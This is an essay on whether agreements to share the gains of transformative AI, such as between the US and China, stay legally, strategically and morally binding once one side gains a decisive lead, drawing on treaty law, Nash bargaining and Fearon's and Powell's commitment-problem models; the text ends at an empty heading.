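# Whether agreements made before a transformative technology still bind after power shifts

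## What it means for an agreement to stay binding

People often agree on who will get what before they know how things will turn out. Business partners divide the profits of a company that has not sold anything yet, and states agree on rules for territory that nobody has explored. A *transformative technology* is one that changes economic or military power on the scale of industrialisation or nuclear weapons. Agreements made in anticipation of one are especially hard to uphold, because the technology that produces the gains may also leave one party strong enough to keep all of them.

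Suppose two rival states, A and B, are both developing a transformative technology. Neither knows which will lead, and they agree to split equally whatever resources the technology opens up. Some years later, A pulls far ahead. It could now take nearly everything, and B could do little to stop it. Whether the agreement still binds A depends on what "binds" means, and the word has three meanings that are easy to confuse.

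Most recent writing on this problem is about advanced AI. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) uses the United States and China as A and B. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.) In that example, each side fears that the other will gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its preferred outcomes on all others and keep that position.

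Such a lead could open up quickly in an *intelligence explosion*, a period of very rapid AI progress driven by AI systems that improve AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. The paper illustrates this pace by compressing the century after 1925 into a decade, so that the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926 and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. Researchers disagree about whether AI will bring anything like this. If it does, A and B could go from roughly equal to grossly unequal faster than diplomats can normally negotiate a treaty.

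### Why anyone would sign early

The basic reason is insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy before lightning strikes the house, but not after. A and B are in the homeowner's position before the strike. Each could end up with almost everything or almost nothing, and a state that fears ruin more than it values doubling an already huge gain will prefer a guaranteed half. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that a sure 20% of future power and resources is worth more to a state than a 20% chance of all of it.

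According to Forethought, the argument requires both states to be averse to risk, to agree on the odds, and to believe that one of them will end up dominant if they make no deal. Agreement on the odds looks like the most fragile condition. If each government is privately confident of winning, each may hold out for well over half, and then no split satisfies both. When all three conditions hold, the joint gain from a deal in Forethought's numerical model is largest at even odds and shrinks towards zero as one side becomes certain to win.

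Once A has won, it no longer needs insurance against losing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* concludes that the winner would no longer have any incentive to share power. That is a little too strong as a general claim, since a winner that still depends on B's minerals or factories has some reason to keep B content. But it is hard to dispute for a winner that needs nothing from anyone.

A will presumably regret signing. Such regret is normal for insurance, where both sides know from the start that one of them will look like the loser in hindsight. A homeowner whose house never burns down cannot ask for the premiums back. Forethought distinguishes this regret from the more serious kind a party feels when it later sees that its reasoning was bad even given what it knew at the time. Only the second kind suggests that something was wrong with the bargain.

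The same logic applies inside a country. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that nearly everyone in the United States might now agree that no tiny group should be able to seize complete control of the government. Once it becomes clear who stands to gain such power from AI, those people have a reason to resist the restriction.

### Three senses of "binding"

An agreement binds as a matter of **law** when it creates an obligation that a legal system recognises, whether or not anyone can enforce it. The basic rule for treaties is *pacta sunt servanda*, Latin for "agreements must be kept". Under Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980), the treaty that sets out how states make and end treaties, every treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. The rule's authority cannot come from the Convention alone, because the Convention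 is itself a treaty and can bind its parties only if treaties are already binding. Its preamble accordingly describes the rule as universally recognised.

Article 26 contains no exception for a party that has become strong. Under Article 42, a treaty ends only through its own provisions or the Convention's rules. The rule closest to A's situation covers fundamental changes of circumstances, and it is narrow. Contract law starts from the same maxim. A party that breaks a contract generally owes damages even if events have made the contract more burdensome than it expected, as O'Keefe explains in *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, a report on legal tools for agreements about advanced AI.

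States also make serious written agreements that create no legal obligations. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body that works to clarify international law, is trying to set out how to recognise them. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) presented the conclusions that the Commission's drafting committee had provisionally adopted. The test is whether the participants intended the agreement to bind them legally, and lawyers have to apply it case by case. An agreement called a memorandum of understanding may or may not be a treaty. Even an express clause denying legal force is only "normally sufficient" to show that an agreement is not legally binding, because other provisions might contradict it. So B's lawyers would first want to know what A and B signed. If both sides intended only a political declaration, A can abandon it without breaking any treaty.

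An agreement can also bind through **incentives**. It is *self-enforcing* if each party prefers to keep it at every stage, given how the others would respond to a breach. While A and B are evenly matched, their agreement may well be self-enforcing, because B can retaliate if A grabs more than its share. This probably stops being true after A pulls ahead. States usually risk reputational damage and sanctions when they break their word, but, as Forethought points out, those threats do not matter much to a state that can gain a decisive strategic advantage by reneging.

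Finally there is **moral** obligation, which concerns whether A ought to keep its word, whatever the law is and whatever A stands to gain.

Each of these can exist without the others:

- A dictator signs away his country's fishing rights in return for a loan, spends the money on a palace and falls from power. The treaty still binds the country in law. If the other state has no means of retaliating, the new government has little reason to comply, and many people would deny that the citizens owe anything morally.
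- Two smuggling gangs divide a city between them. No court would recognise the deal and neither gang owes the other anything, but both stick to it because a war would cost them more than the extra streets are worth.
- A man promises a dying friend, with nobody else in the room, that he will look after her letters. He has made no contract and would lose nothing by throwing the letters away. Most people would still think he should keep them.

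In the case of A and B, the shift in power mainly changes incentives. If they signed a treaty, it still legally binds A just as before. Whether A is still morally bound is open to argument, though it is hard to see how becoming richer could by itself cancel a promise about what to do on becoming richer. A lawyer and a military strategist could therefore both be right while disagreeing about whether the agreement still binds A, because the lawyer would be judging A's legal obligations and the strategist its incentives.

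### Four ways an agreement can fail

The most obvious failure is **open breach**, where A announces that it is keeping 90% of the resources. The treaty stays in force, and A is violating it. Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* gives the victim of a material breach of a two-party treaty the right to terminate the treaty or suspend it, wholly or in part. This right is a useful threat between equals, but it is close to worthless for B, because ending the treaty would release A from the promise that B wants it to keep. B can also lose the right under Article 45 if it knows about the breach and goes along with it by its conduct, and a weak state facing a much stronger one has plenty of reasons to keep quiet.

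A may not need to break the agreement if it can make a **lawful exit**. Article 54 allows a party to withdraw under the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the parties consent. If A and B included a clause allowing withdrawal on six months' notice, A can leave after giving that notice, and B has no legal complaint. Without such a clause, Article 56 bars withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Even then, the departing state must give at least twelve months' notice. A year is normally enough time for the other side to adjust. But at a century of progress per decade, a year would contain roughly ten ordinary years of technological change, and A's lead might be very different by the end of the notice period.

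**Renegotiation under pressure** still involves formal consent. A proposes to change the split from 50–50 to 90–10, and B accepts because it expects to get nothing otherwise. Article 39 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets parties amend a treaty by agreement, so the new terms replace the old ones and A has violated nothing. Article 52 makes a treaty void if a state procured it by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the United Nations Charter. But the article does not mention economic pressure, and A may not need to threaten force if it can refuse to share a technology that B badly needs.

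Agreements that expire are especially vulnerable to this kind of pressure. Forethought considers a deal that covers only the next twenty years or so, with a promise to renegotiate near the end. This spares both sides from committing themselves forever on the basis of early guesses. But both know that the second set of terms will reflect the balance of power at the time, so they may race for the stronger position as the date approaches, causing the first deal to collapse too.

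The last and least visible failure is a **loss of effect**, in which the agreement stays in force, and every party may even comply, but it no longer achieves what they made it for. Suppose the treaty between A and B lists the resources to be split as oil, farmland, certain minerals and a band of the radio spectrum. A hands over half of each on time, but it has also built industry in space that dwarfs everything on Earth, so the listed resources no longer matter. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a similar case, in which the first country or company to grab resources beyond Earth comes to dominate the others without military action, and even without making them worse off in absolute terms.

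O'Keefe gives a small historical example of this. A Californian business had signed a long-term lease on a neon sign before the outbreak of war brought restrictions on lighting at night. Nobody had broken the contract, but the sign was useless to the renter. O'Keefe worries that advanced AI could do this on a much larger scale and leave the wording of earlier plans "irrelevant, incoherent, or suboptimal". The treaty's list of minerals would be irrelevant. A clause that gave A and B equal numbers of soldiers might become incoherent if software that either side could copy did most of the fighting.

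B would have some legal basis to object. Under Article 31 of the Convention, states must interpret a treaty in good faith and in light of its object and purpose, so if the text had promised half of "all future resources", B could argue that the phrase includes asteroids. It would be much harder to argue that a list of four named items includes them.

### What the parties cannot know when they sign

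A and B could avoid some of this with better drafting, but not all of it. According to O'Keefe, the more radical the change people expect, the more reason they have to make these agreements and the harder the agreements are to write. He divides the difficulty into three parts and gives an everyday example of each.

*Uncertainty* means knowing the possible outcomes but not which one will occur, as with a coin toss. If the only question is whether A or B will lead, the treaty can specify what happens in each case, and the insurance argument works.

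*Indeterminacy* means not knowing what the possible outcomes are. O'Keefe imagines an opaque bag that holds one die with an unknown number of sides. Someone who rolls it can't know beforehand whether a seven is possible, because the die might have six sides or twelve. Similarly, A and B may have planned carefully for either of them to lead but never considered that a private company might lead instead, in which case neither government would have the resources it promised to share.

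*Unfamiliarity* can remain even when there is no doubt about what will happen. O'Keefe writes that if he knew he would be sent to Uzbekistan, the outcome would be certain and determinate, but he would not really know what to expect because he has never been there. Negotiators with a correct forecast could be in the same position. Forethought mentions that people might one day trade permits to capture a fraction of the Sun's energy, and it is not obvious that anyone today could say what half of those permits would be worth to B, or what B should accept in exchange.

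Bargains over unfamiliar assets have gone badly before. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for an equal share of the national wealth. The vouchers were real, but most people were struggling through hyperinflation and had no experience of equity markets. Forethought recounts that they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums. A small number of insiders ended up with much of the wealth.

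## How a new technology changes bargaining power

A house seller with three other buyers waiting can hold out for a better price than a seller with none, even if the houses are identical. *Bargaining power* is a party's ability to obtain favourable terms. It depends largely on how much the others need that party and on its *outside option*, which is what it would get without an agreement. A transformative technology can change both after the parties have signed.

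### The Nash split

The mathematician John Nash proposed a standard model of how two parties divide a gain. In its simplest form, each party gets its outside option plus half of what remains.

Suppose A and B can produce 100 by cooperating, and each would get 30 alone. Cooperation adds 40, and if they split that gain equally, each gets 50. A new technology then changes what they would get alone to 70 for A and 10 for B. Cooperation now adds only 20, so an equal split of the gain leaves A with 80 and B with 20.

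Suppose A agreed to a 50–50 split before the technology arrived. A can now get 70 by walking away, or 80 by threatening to walk away and forcing new terms. B would get 20 under the new terms but only 10 if the agreement collapsed, so it may sign quickly even though A promised it 50.

More generally, if the total is T and the outside options are a and b, A gets T/2 + (a − b)/2. Weakening B by 20 therefore improves A's terms as much as strengthening A by 20, but an old agreement is in more danger when A becomes stronger. If B's outside option falls to 10 and A's stays at 30, the formula gives a new split of 60–40. But A would get only 30 by leaving, so B could reasonably dismiss a threat to leave and insist on its 50. Once A's outside option passes 50, the threat is credible because A would get more by leaving than by keeping the old agreement.

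The model assumes that both sides know these numbers and bargain equally well. Real negotiators often don't, but the model is good enough to show what a technology has to change before a deal comes under strain.

### What the technology changes

The simplest change is that A can **do better alone**. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading today, the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Forethought thinks AI could lift the American share above half, and that a rise like Britain's during the Industrial Revolution would take it to about 70%. The United States could then survive a break in trade that temporarily cut every country's output to a third, and still outgrow the others. It might never need to stop trading, because its partners would know this when they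 negotiated. Using that threat to get better terms would be renegotiation under pressure, while leaving would be lawful exit if the trade agreement allows withdrawal.

A can also come to **need B less**. Germany once relied on natural saltpetre to make explosives, until the Haber–Bosch process reduced that reliance. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) say in *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, that the process slowly destabilised alliances and power structures. They note that researchers are now using AI to look for alternatives to rare earth elements. Such a discovery helps the buyer at the supplier's expense. The buyer seldom has to break a contract, since it can let the old one expire and offer a lower price for the next. Workers and citizens could lose bargaining power in a similar way if employers and governments stopped needing their labour.

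**Immunity from retaliation** matters because A's outside option depends partly on how B would respond. For example, A may always have been able to seize 70, but B would have destroyed 40 of it in response, leaving A with 30. A defence that blocks B's response raises A's outside option to 70 without making A any richer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes an extreme case, in which missile defences are so effective that a nuclear-armed state could strike first without fear of retaliation. A state in that position could abandon an agreement without a withdrawal clause or B's consent, so open breach becomes much more likely.

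A may instead keep the agreement and compete through **conduct that the text does not cover**. Suppose A and B agree to keep equal numbers of nuclear-armed submarines, which are valuable because they are hard to find. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040, the last of twelve planned American submarines would not yet have had its first deployment, but the science would be fifty years beyond the level expected when that submarine retired. If only A had the new sensors, the agreement would lose its effect even though both sides complied with it, because the fleets would still be equal in number but only A's would be safe.

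A party may sell something at a low price before a new technology makes it valuable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a leading country or company could buy up land, minerals or exclusive rights to sites for power generation before others recognise their importance. Such gains can last for centuries. The paper gives the example of Russia, whose territory grew fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because of better military technology, and which still owes much of its power to that land. Once the value of what was sold becomes clear, the seller has strong reason to reopen the deal. If the seller is too weak to do so, the sale remains valid even though it is no longer the fair exchange the seller thought it was making.

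**Cheating can become harder to see.** Big scientific advances have usually needed many people, which gave rivals some idea of what was going on. According to Pruet and colleagues, advances made inside a small data centre might be essentially impossible to observe from outside. If A had promised to share its military discoveries, it could keep the best ones and B might never know. This helps whichever side is more willing to cheat, and that need not be the stronger side. It also hurts an honest A, which would struggle to prove its honesty to a suspicious B. (The same technologies might make cheating easier to see, which would strengthen the agreement.)

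Finally, events may move faster than courts or diplomats. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of American regulators during the Covid pandemic, who held a key meeting on the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because they had to give at least 15 days' public notice. If a decade brought a century of progress, a tribunal that took three years to decide whether A had broken the agreement would rule after thirty years' worth of change at the ordinary pace. This favors the party that moves first, because an open breach may be irreversible by the time anyone rules against it.

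Haste can also cause mistakes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that military AI would leave governments less time to make decisions in a crisis. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis negotiations, believed that the United States would probably have chosen a much riskier course if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

### Firms and the obsolescing bargain

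The party with the better technology doesn't always end up stronger. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes Raymond Vernon's 1971 theory about multinational companies and the governments of the countries where they invest. The initial bargain favours the company, because the government wants its money and expertise. Once the company has invested, the government can use its assets as leverage, and power shifts towards the government. Vernon called this the *obsolescing bargain*.

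Under the Nash split, each side gets its outside option, which is what it would have without a deal, plus half of the remaining value. Suppose a mine costs 40 to build and will produce 100. Before construction, the company can keep its 40 and go elsewhere, while the government would get nothing from the undeveloped site. The company therefore gets 70, which is its 40 plus half of the other 60, and the government gets 30. After construction, the company can't recover the 40 it spent, so its outside option falls to zero and the new split is 50–50. Its profit drops from 30 to 10. If the government has meanwhile learned to run the mine well enough to earn 40 by itself, the company gets only 30 and loses 10.

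A company that foresees this may never build the mine, even though both sides would benefit from it. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a mutually beneficial deal fails because one party will later have reason to break it and cannot credibly promise not to.

*Obsolescence of the Obsolescing Bargain* argues that governments can no longer easily renegotiate natural resource contracts when foreign investors make a windfall. Investment treaties now protect investors who don't want to renegotiate. In the mining example, suppose the government would have to pay the company 20 in compensation if talks broke down. This raises the company's outside option by 20 and lowers the government's by 20, which restores the original 70–30 split. Compensation has this effect only if the government expects to have to pay it.

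In *Global Value Chains as a Constraint on Sovereignty*, Moehlecke, Thrall and Wellhausen (2019) studied regulations that multinational companies had challenged through investor–state arbitration, in which a company brings a claim against a government before an international tribunal. A government that loses must compensate the company but does not have to undo the regulation. Governments nevertheless undid about 24% of the disputed regulations between 1987 and 2017. They were more likely to do so when the company came from a country with deep links to global value chains, the networks through which firms in different countries make parts of the same product. Moehlecke and colleagues suggest that some companies keep their leverage because they can disrupt those networks.

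Arbitration data cannot show how often concessions (contracts that let a company run a mine, a road or a water system) are renegotiated overall. They omit companies that accept worse terms without disputing them and governments that want better terms but decide not to ask. The 24% figure still suggests that some investors have more power after sinking capital into a country than Vernon's simple story implies.

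An AI leader could end up in the mining company's position. Even if the United States leads, Forethought expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen abroad, because most of the world's workers and factories are outside the country. An American company that built many robot factories in Germany would have a lot of capital it couldn't take home. It might keep its bargaining power if the factories depended on software it could switch off from California. Competition between AI companies would weaken the threat of a shutdown, and Forethought thinks such competition could leave German firms with most of the gains.

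### Could AI give one state a decisive advantage?

A mining company can hope that a tribunal will make a government pay, but B has no such hope if A becomes powerful enough to ignore everyone else. Some writers think AI could produce that kind of power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites several of them, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who thinks a lead of only months could be decisive, even against nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns of a "strategic monopoly" that would leave rivals subject to one state's will. AI might, for example, reveal the locations of nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers.

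*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that, to get that far against a nuclear power, AI would have to undermine that country's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the policy experts Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy describe three ways to do this. A state could destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build defences that stop the missiles.

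They think all three will probably remain out of reach. Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar, the ocean is noisy, and the vessels are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could combine data from thousands of sensors, but the other side could jam the sensors or confuse them with recordings of submarines. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that found nine out of ten would still face disaster. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects ballistic missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

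Others share these doubts. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that nobody can directly hack American nuclear weapons because they are not networked, though it says the systems that transmit launch orders might be vulnerable. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports Edward Geist's argument that AI may help the side that is hiding by making military deception more effective. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider it "not at all clear" that a decisive strategic advantage will be possible, and cite forthcoming work by Coates that concludes one is unlikely.

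Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that disarming a nuclear power has been too expensive rather than physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. If the interceptor costs $100,000, it becomes worth building. A state with a large AI lead might then afford radar satellites that detect submarine wakes, underwater drones that follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space. Its rival could build more missiles, but would pay more for each one than the leader paid to counter it.

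Pimpale expects AI to cut military hardware costs about tenfold by the mid-2030s, but in his calculation an interceptor becomes a hundred times cheaper. A tenfold cut would only bring its cost down to that of the missile. He supports his forecast with the financial accounts of two rocket companies, where research, development and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. Eliminating all of that would cut costs only two- or threefold, so the rest of the saving has to come from production. Some of it could, since production includes plenty of office work, and parts are often expensive mainly because of the research and testing behind them. But cheap interceptors wouldn't remove the need to find nearly every submarine at the same moment.

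Much of this disagreement is about speed. The case for deterrence assumes that states have time to respond with quieter submarines or better decoys. If a century of progress took a decade, twenty years of progress would take two, which makes Stefanick's forecast less reassuring. Lalwani accepts that a very fast takeoff could change the conclusion. The size of the lead also matters. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that the United States would not automatically dominate China by reaching superintelligence a week earlier, and that China is unlikely to lose its great-power status if its AI stays nearly as good as the United States'.

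Even a state that could win might be unwilling to try. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system's output if it gave the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. A weaker state could also automate its response. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that such automation might appeal to states that are losing ground. This could preserve deterrence but would also increase the risk of accidental war.

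On this evidence, a disarming strike against a major nuclear power looks unlikely unless AI progress is very fast and one side has a large lead. But a state might become dominant without attacking anyone. Forethought considers a world in which automated workers build more automated workers, so the growth rate rises over time. In its simple model, output at time t is Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is starting output and k is a constant. A country that starts twice as large as its rival also starts growing at twice the rate, so the gap keeps widening.

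Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth significantly. Its own biggest doubt is about *technological diffusion*, the spread of inventions through trade, copying and theft, which lets followers adopt the leader's hard-won discoveries. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the world only if it made a concerted effort to stop this diffusion. For example, the American government would have to block many profitable sales by its own companies. Export controls on AI chips are a small step in that direction.

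An agreement to share gains could fail with a much smaller shift in power. Winter-Levy describes contests between nuclear states as a "balance of nerves", in which the side that cares more about the issue has an advantage. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage over matters that Russia considers vital. Nuclear weapons might therefore protect B from invasion. But it is hard to imagine B risking its own cities because A handed over 20% of the metal from its asteroid mines instead of 50%. A would be tempted to break such a promise once it had an outside option better than the share it agreed to accept, even if it did not dominate the world.

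### Technologies that strengthen an agreement

Better verification can make an agreement more stable. Suppose A gets 50 if it complies and 70 if it cheats undetected. If B catches A cheating, B retaliates and A gets 30. When the chance of detection is one in four, cheating yields 60 on average, so A has reason to cheat. When the chance is above one half, A does better by complying.

AI might make hidden activity easier to detect by inferring it from information that nobody thought to protect. It might also make detection harder by moving more research into sealed data centres. Pruet and colleagues think both could happen at once. Patell and Guest list verifying claims about AI systems among the unsolved technical problems.

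Technology can also help by making cooperation more valuable. If AI raised what A and B could produce together from 100 to 200, an equal split would give A 100. With an outside option of 70, A would lose 30 by leaving. A could still demand more, because the Nash split would now be 130–70, but any threat to leave would be a bluff. This larger gain from cooperation is plausible as long as AI is useful only in combination with other countries' factories and raw materials, and less plausible once A can build everything at home.

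Verification does little to deter a party that retaliation cannot hurt. If A keeps its 70 even after B catches it, it gains by cheating, however good the inspectors are. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests a more direct restraint, in which two countries verifiably program their automated militaries to obey a treaty. If A's generals then ordered a breach, their own forces would not carry it out. A would have to accept this restriction before it pulled ahead.

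## Why a coming shift in power can undo a deal

A state that expects to pull ahead of a rival often benefits from promising restraint beforehand, since the rival might otherwise attack out of fear. But the rival can foresee that the state may have little reason to keep its promise once it is stronger. This is the same commitment problem that stopped the company from building its mine, except that the party at risk may now have an army and could attack before power shifts.

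### The promise a rising state can't make

The political scientist James Fearon asks in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why rational governments ever fight. War destroys things the two sides could have divided between them, so there should usually be a peaceful settlement that both prefer. His two main explanations are that governments may hide or exaggerate their strength and determination, and that they may be unable to trust each other to uphold a settlement. The second problem can cause a war even when each side knows everything about the other.

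Suppose A is weaker than B today but will be much stronger next year. A would gladly promise to keep accepting a small share. Next year, though, A will be able to demand more, and B will have to give way or fight with worse odds. So B has to choose between fighting now and accepting whatever A leaves it later, and if the shift is large enough, B will fight now.

Neither side has to be greedy or mistaken for this to happen. On Fearon's account, B may fear the peace it will have to accept once A is stronger, even if it doesn't expect A to attack. In 1914, for example, German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Even if Russia never attacked, it would be able to pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, which Austrian and German leaders thought could destabilise Austria-Hungary. Russia might in principle have promised not to push so hard, but Fearon thinks such a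 promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

A deal can also create the shift in power that undermines it. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. Finland refused, and one of its main reasons was that it feared he would use them to press for more. The Soviet Union and Finland went to war. In theory, a concession has this effect only if it causes a sudden jump in power. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) describes a later result of Fearon's in which the stronger side takes a series of small gains and the weaker side never has enough reason to fight. The result doesn't hold if one of those gains, such as a mountain pass, abruptly changes who would win.

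### How large a shift is too large

Powell uses a simple model to find the point at which a deal must fail. A and B divide an income of 1 every year. Each values next year's income at δ times this year's, so the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − δ). Either can start a war, which permanently destroys a share d of the income and gives the winner all the rest. A would win a war this year with probability p, and a war in any later year with the higher probability p′.

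1. If B fights now, it expects (1 − p)(1 − d)/(1 − δ).
2. If B waits, the most it can get this year is the entire income, 1.
3. From next year, A could expect p′(1 − d) a year by fighting, so it won't accept less. That leaves B at most 1 − p′(1 − d) a year, which is worth δ[1 − p′(1 − d)]/(1 − δ) today.
4. B fights if the first amount is larger than the other two combined. Multiplying through by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives

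δp′ − p > d/(1 − d)

The left side measures how much A's military prospects improve, discounted for the delay. The right side grows as war becomes more destructive. When states are very patient (δ close to 1), the formula becomes the simpler condition that Powell gives, Δ(1 − d) > d, where p + Δ is the later probability.

For example, let p = 0.3, δ = 0.9 and d = 0.2. The whole stream is worth 10, and the right side of the condition is 0.25. If A's chance of winning will rise from 0.3 to 0.9, the left side is 0.51, and the deal fails because B expects 5.6 from fighting now and at most about 3.5 from waiting.

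Both sides would do better with a permanent 65–35 split in B's favour than with this war. The split would give B 6.5 and A 3.5, while A expects only 2.4 from the war. But A would not go on accepting its 0.35 a year under the split, because from next year it could get 0.72 a year by fighting.

If A's chance will rise only to 0.5, the left side is 0.15 and the deal can hold, because B could get as much as 6.4 by waiting, which is more than 5.6.

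That second result depends on B making all the offers in this version of the model, which lets B keep everything the two sides save by avoiding war. If they divided those savings equally from next year on, as in the Nash split, B would get only 5.5 from waiting and would narrowly prefer to fight. Powell's condition therefore identifies deals that must fail, but other deals may also fail if the rising state bargains hard.

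The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. Suppose A's chance of winning still goes from 0.3 to 0.9, but in six equal yearly steps. B could then keep all the income for six years, and A would accept this because its position was improving anyway. This arrangement would be worth about 6.2 to B, so B would have no reason to attack. An intelligence explosion, however, looks more like the single jump than this gradual shift.

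Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, shows that the same problem appears in models of coups and civil wars. In one, by Acemoglu and Robinson, a poor majority governs during an economic crisis and wants to buy off a rich elite that is considering a coup. One year of low taxes isn't enough, so the poor have to promise several years of them. Once the economy recovers, the rich would lose too much from a coup to threaten one, and the poor no longer have any reason to keep taxes low. The rich foresee this, so they seize power during the crisis.

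In general, bargaining breaks down when the rising side's gain in power, measured by what it could secure by force, exceeds the total that peace would save. In the example where A's chance of winning rises to 0.9, war would destroy 2. A could secure 2.4 by fighting now or 7.2 by fighting next year, which is worth 6.48 after discounting. The gain is therefore about 4.1, roughly twice what peace would save.

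### Why retaliation stops working

Many agreements hold without any enforcer because the parties expect to keep dealing with each other. Suppose A gets 50 a year if it complies. If it cheats, it gets 70 that year, but B's retaliation then holds it to 30 a year. A complies if

50/(1 − δ) ≥ 70 + 30δ/(1 − δ)

which is true when δ is at least 0.5. More generally, if compliance pays C a year, cheating pays D once and punishment leaves P a year afterwards, A complies when δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P). A patient A keeps its word because it cares about the years of punishment that would follow.

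Now suppose that cheating once leaves B unable to retaliate. A gets 70 this year and every year after, which is worth 70/(1 − δ). This is more than the 50/(1 − δ) from complying for any δ, so no amount of patience will make A comply. Patience makes cheating more attractive, because a patient A puts more value on the later gains.

Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, the prospect of meeting again many times doesn't deter either from shooting, because the victim would be dead and couldn't retaliate.

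B's threats can lose their force even if B is not wiped out. Powell describes a model by de Figueiredo in which two political parties can overturn each other's policies whenever they hold office. A party that is rarely in office has few chances to retaliate, so its rival has little reason to leave its policies alone. When the weak party does win office, it may therefore protect its policies with cumbersome procedures that make them hard to change, even though both parties would be better off with flexible ones.

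Forethought lists three requirements for the threat of retaliation to sustain a resource-sharing deal between great powers. Each side must be able to observe the other's resources and capabilities well enough, both must care enough about future cooperation, and growth must stay balanced enough that no single defection is decisive. The third requirement fails if one side gains a decisive strategic advantage.

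### What an early deal is worth

Even a fragile deal may be worth trying for if the gains are large enough. Forethought estimates these gains with a model in which, without a deal, either the United States or China ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the other ends up with 1. Utility is the base-10 logarithm of resources, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

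Losing gives a utility of 0 and winning gives 4, so at even odds a race has an expected utility of 2. Having 100 units for certain also gives a utility of 2, so each side would accept any guarantee of more than 100 units. Satisfying both takes only 200 of the 10,000 units, which leaves a *surplus* of 9,800 for them to bargain over.

If the leader's chance of winning is p, it will accept no less than 10^(4p) units, and the laggard will accept no less than 10^(4(1 − p)). The surplus shrinks as the race becomes more lopsided:

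| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader accepts | Least the laggard accepts | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

The leader will accept an equal split until its chance of winning passes about 92.5%. At a 99% chance, a deal is possible only if the leader gets at least 91% of everything.

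Waiting also reduces the surplus on average. News will move the odds, but if both sides form their beliefs sensibly, they cannot expect a move in any particular direction, because they would already have adjusted their estimates. Suppose the leader's chance of winning is 80% today and will be either 70% or 90% next year, both equally likely. The surplus will then be 9,353 or 6,016, an average of about 7,685, compared with 8,409 today. The average falls because a move towards certainty lowers the surplus by more than an equal move towards even odds raises it, since the surplus drops more and more steeply as the race becomes one-sided.

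Forethought shows that this holds from any starting odds. If the two sides will always split the surplus in the same proportions, the leader has some reason to hold out, because its alternative to a deal, racing, improves on average over time. But delay wastes some of the surplus, so the laggard can offer the leader a larger share for signing now and still be better off than if it waited. This assumes that the leader will keep its promise. If the laggard expects the leader to break it, the laggard gains nothing by offering a larger share.

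With logarithmic utility, a deal is possible even if the two sides disagree widely about the odds. If each government is 90% confident that it will win, each demands 3,981 units, which leaves about 2,040 over. Both governments reject an equal split only if each puts its own chance of winning above 92.5%. But this tolerance for overconfidence depends on assuming extreme risk aversion. If utility is instead the square root of resources, the limit falls to about 70%. If it is linear, there is no surplus even when both sides agree on the odds.

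The assumption of **a single winner who takes nearly everything** matters more. A nuclear-armed loser would probably keep much more than one unit in 10,000. If the loser kept 1,000 and the winner got 9,000, each side would accept a guaranteed 3,000 in place of an even chance of winning, and the surplus would fall from 9,800 to 4,000. Allowing for a stalemate reduces the surplus less. If there were a 50% chance that nobody won and each side ended up with 5,000, the surplus would still be almost 8,600. Early deals therefore remain valuable in the model under quite different assumptions, but its figure of 98% of all future resources does not hold.

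### After one side has won

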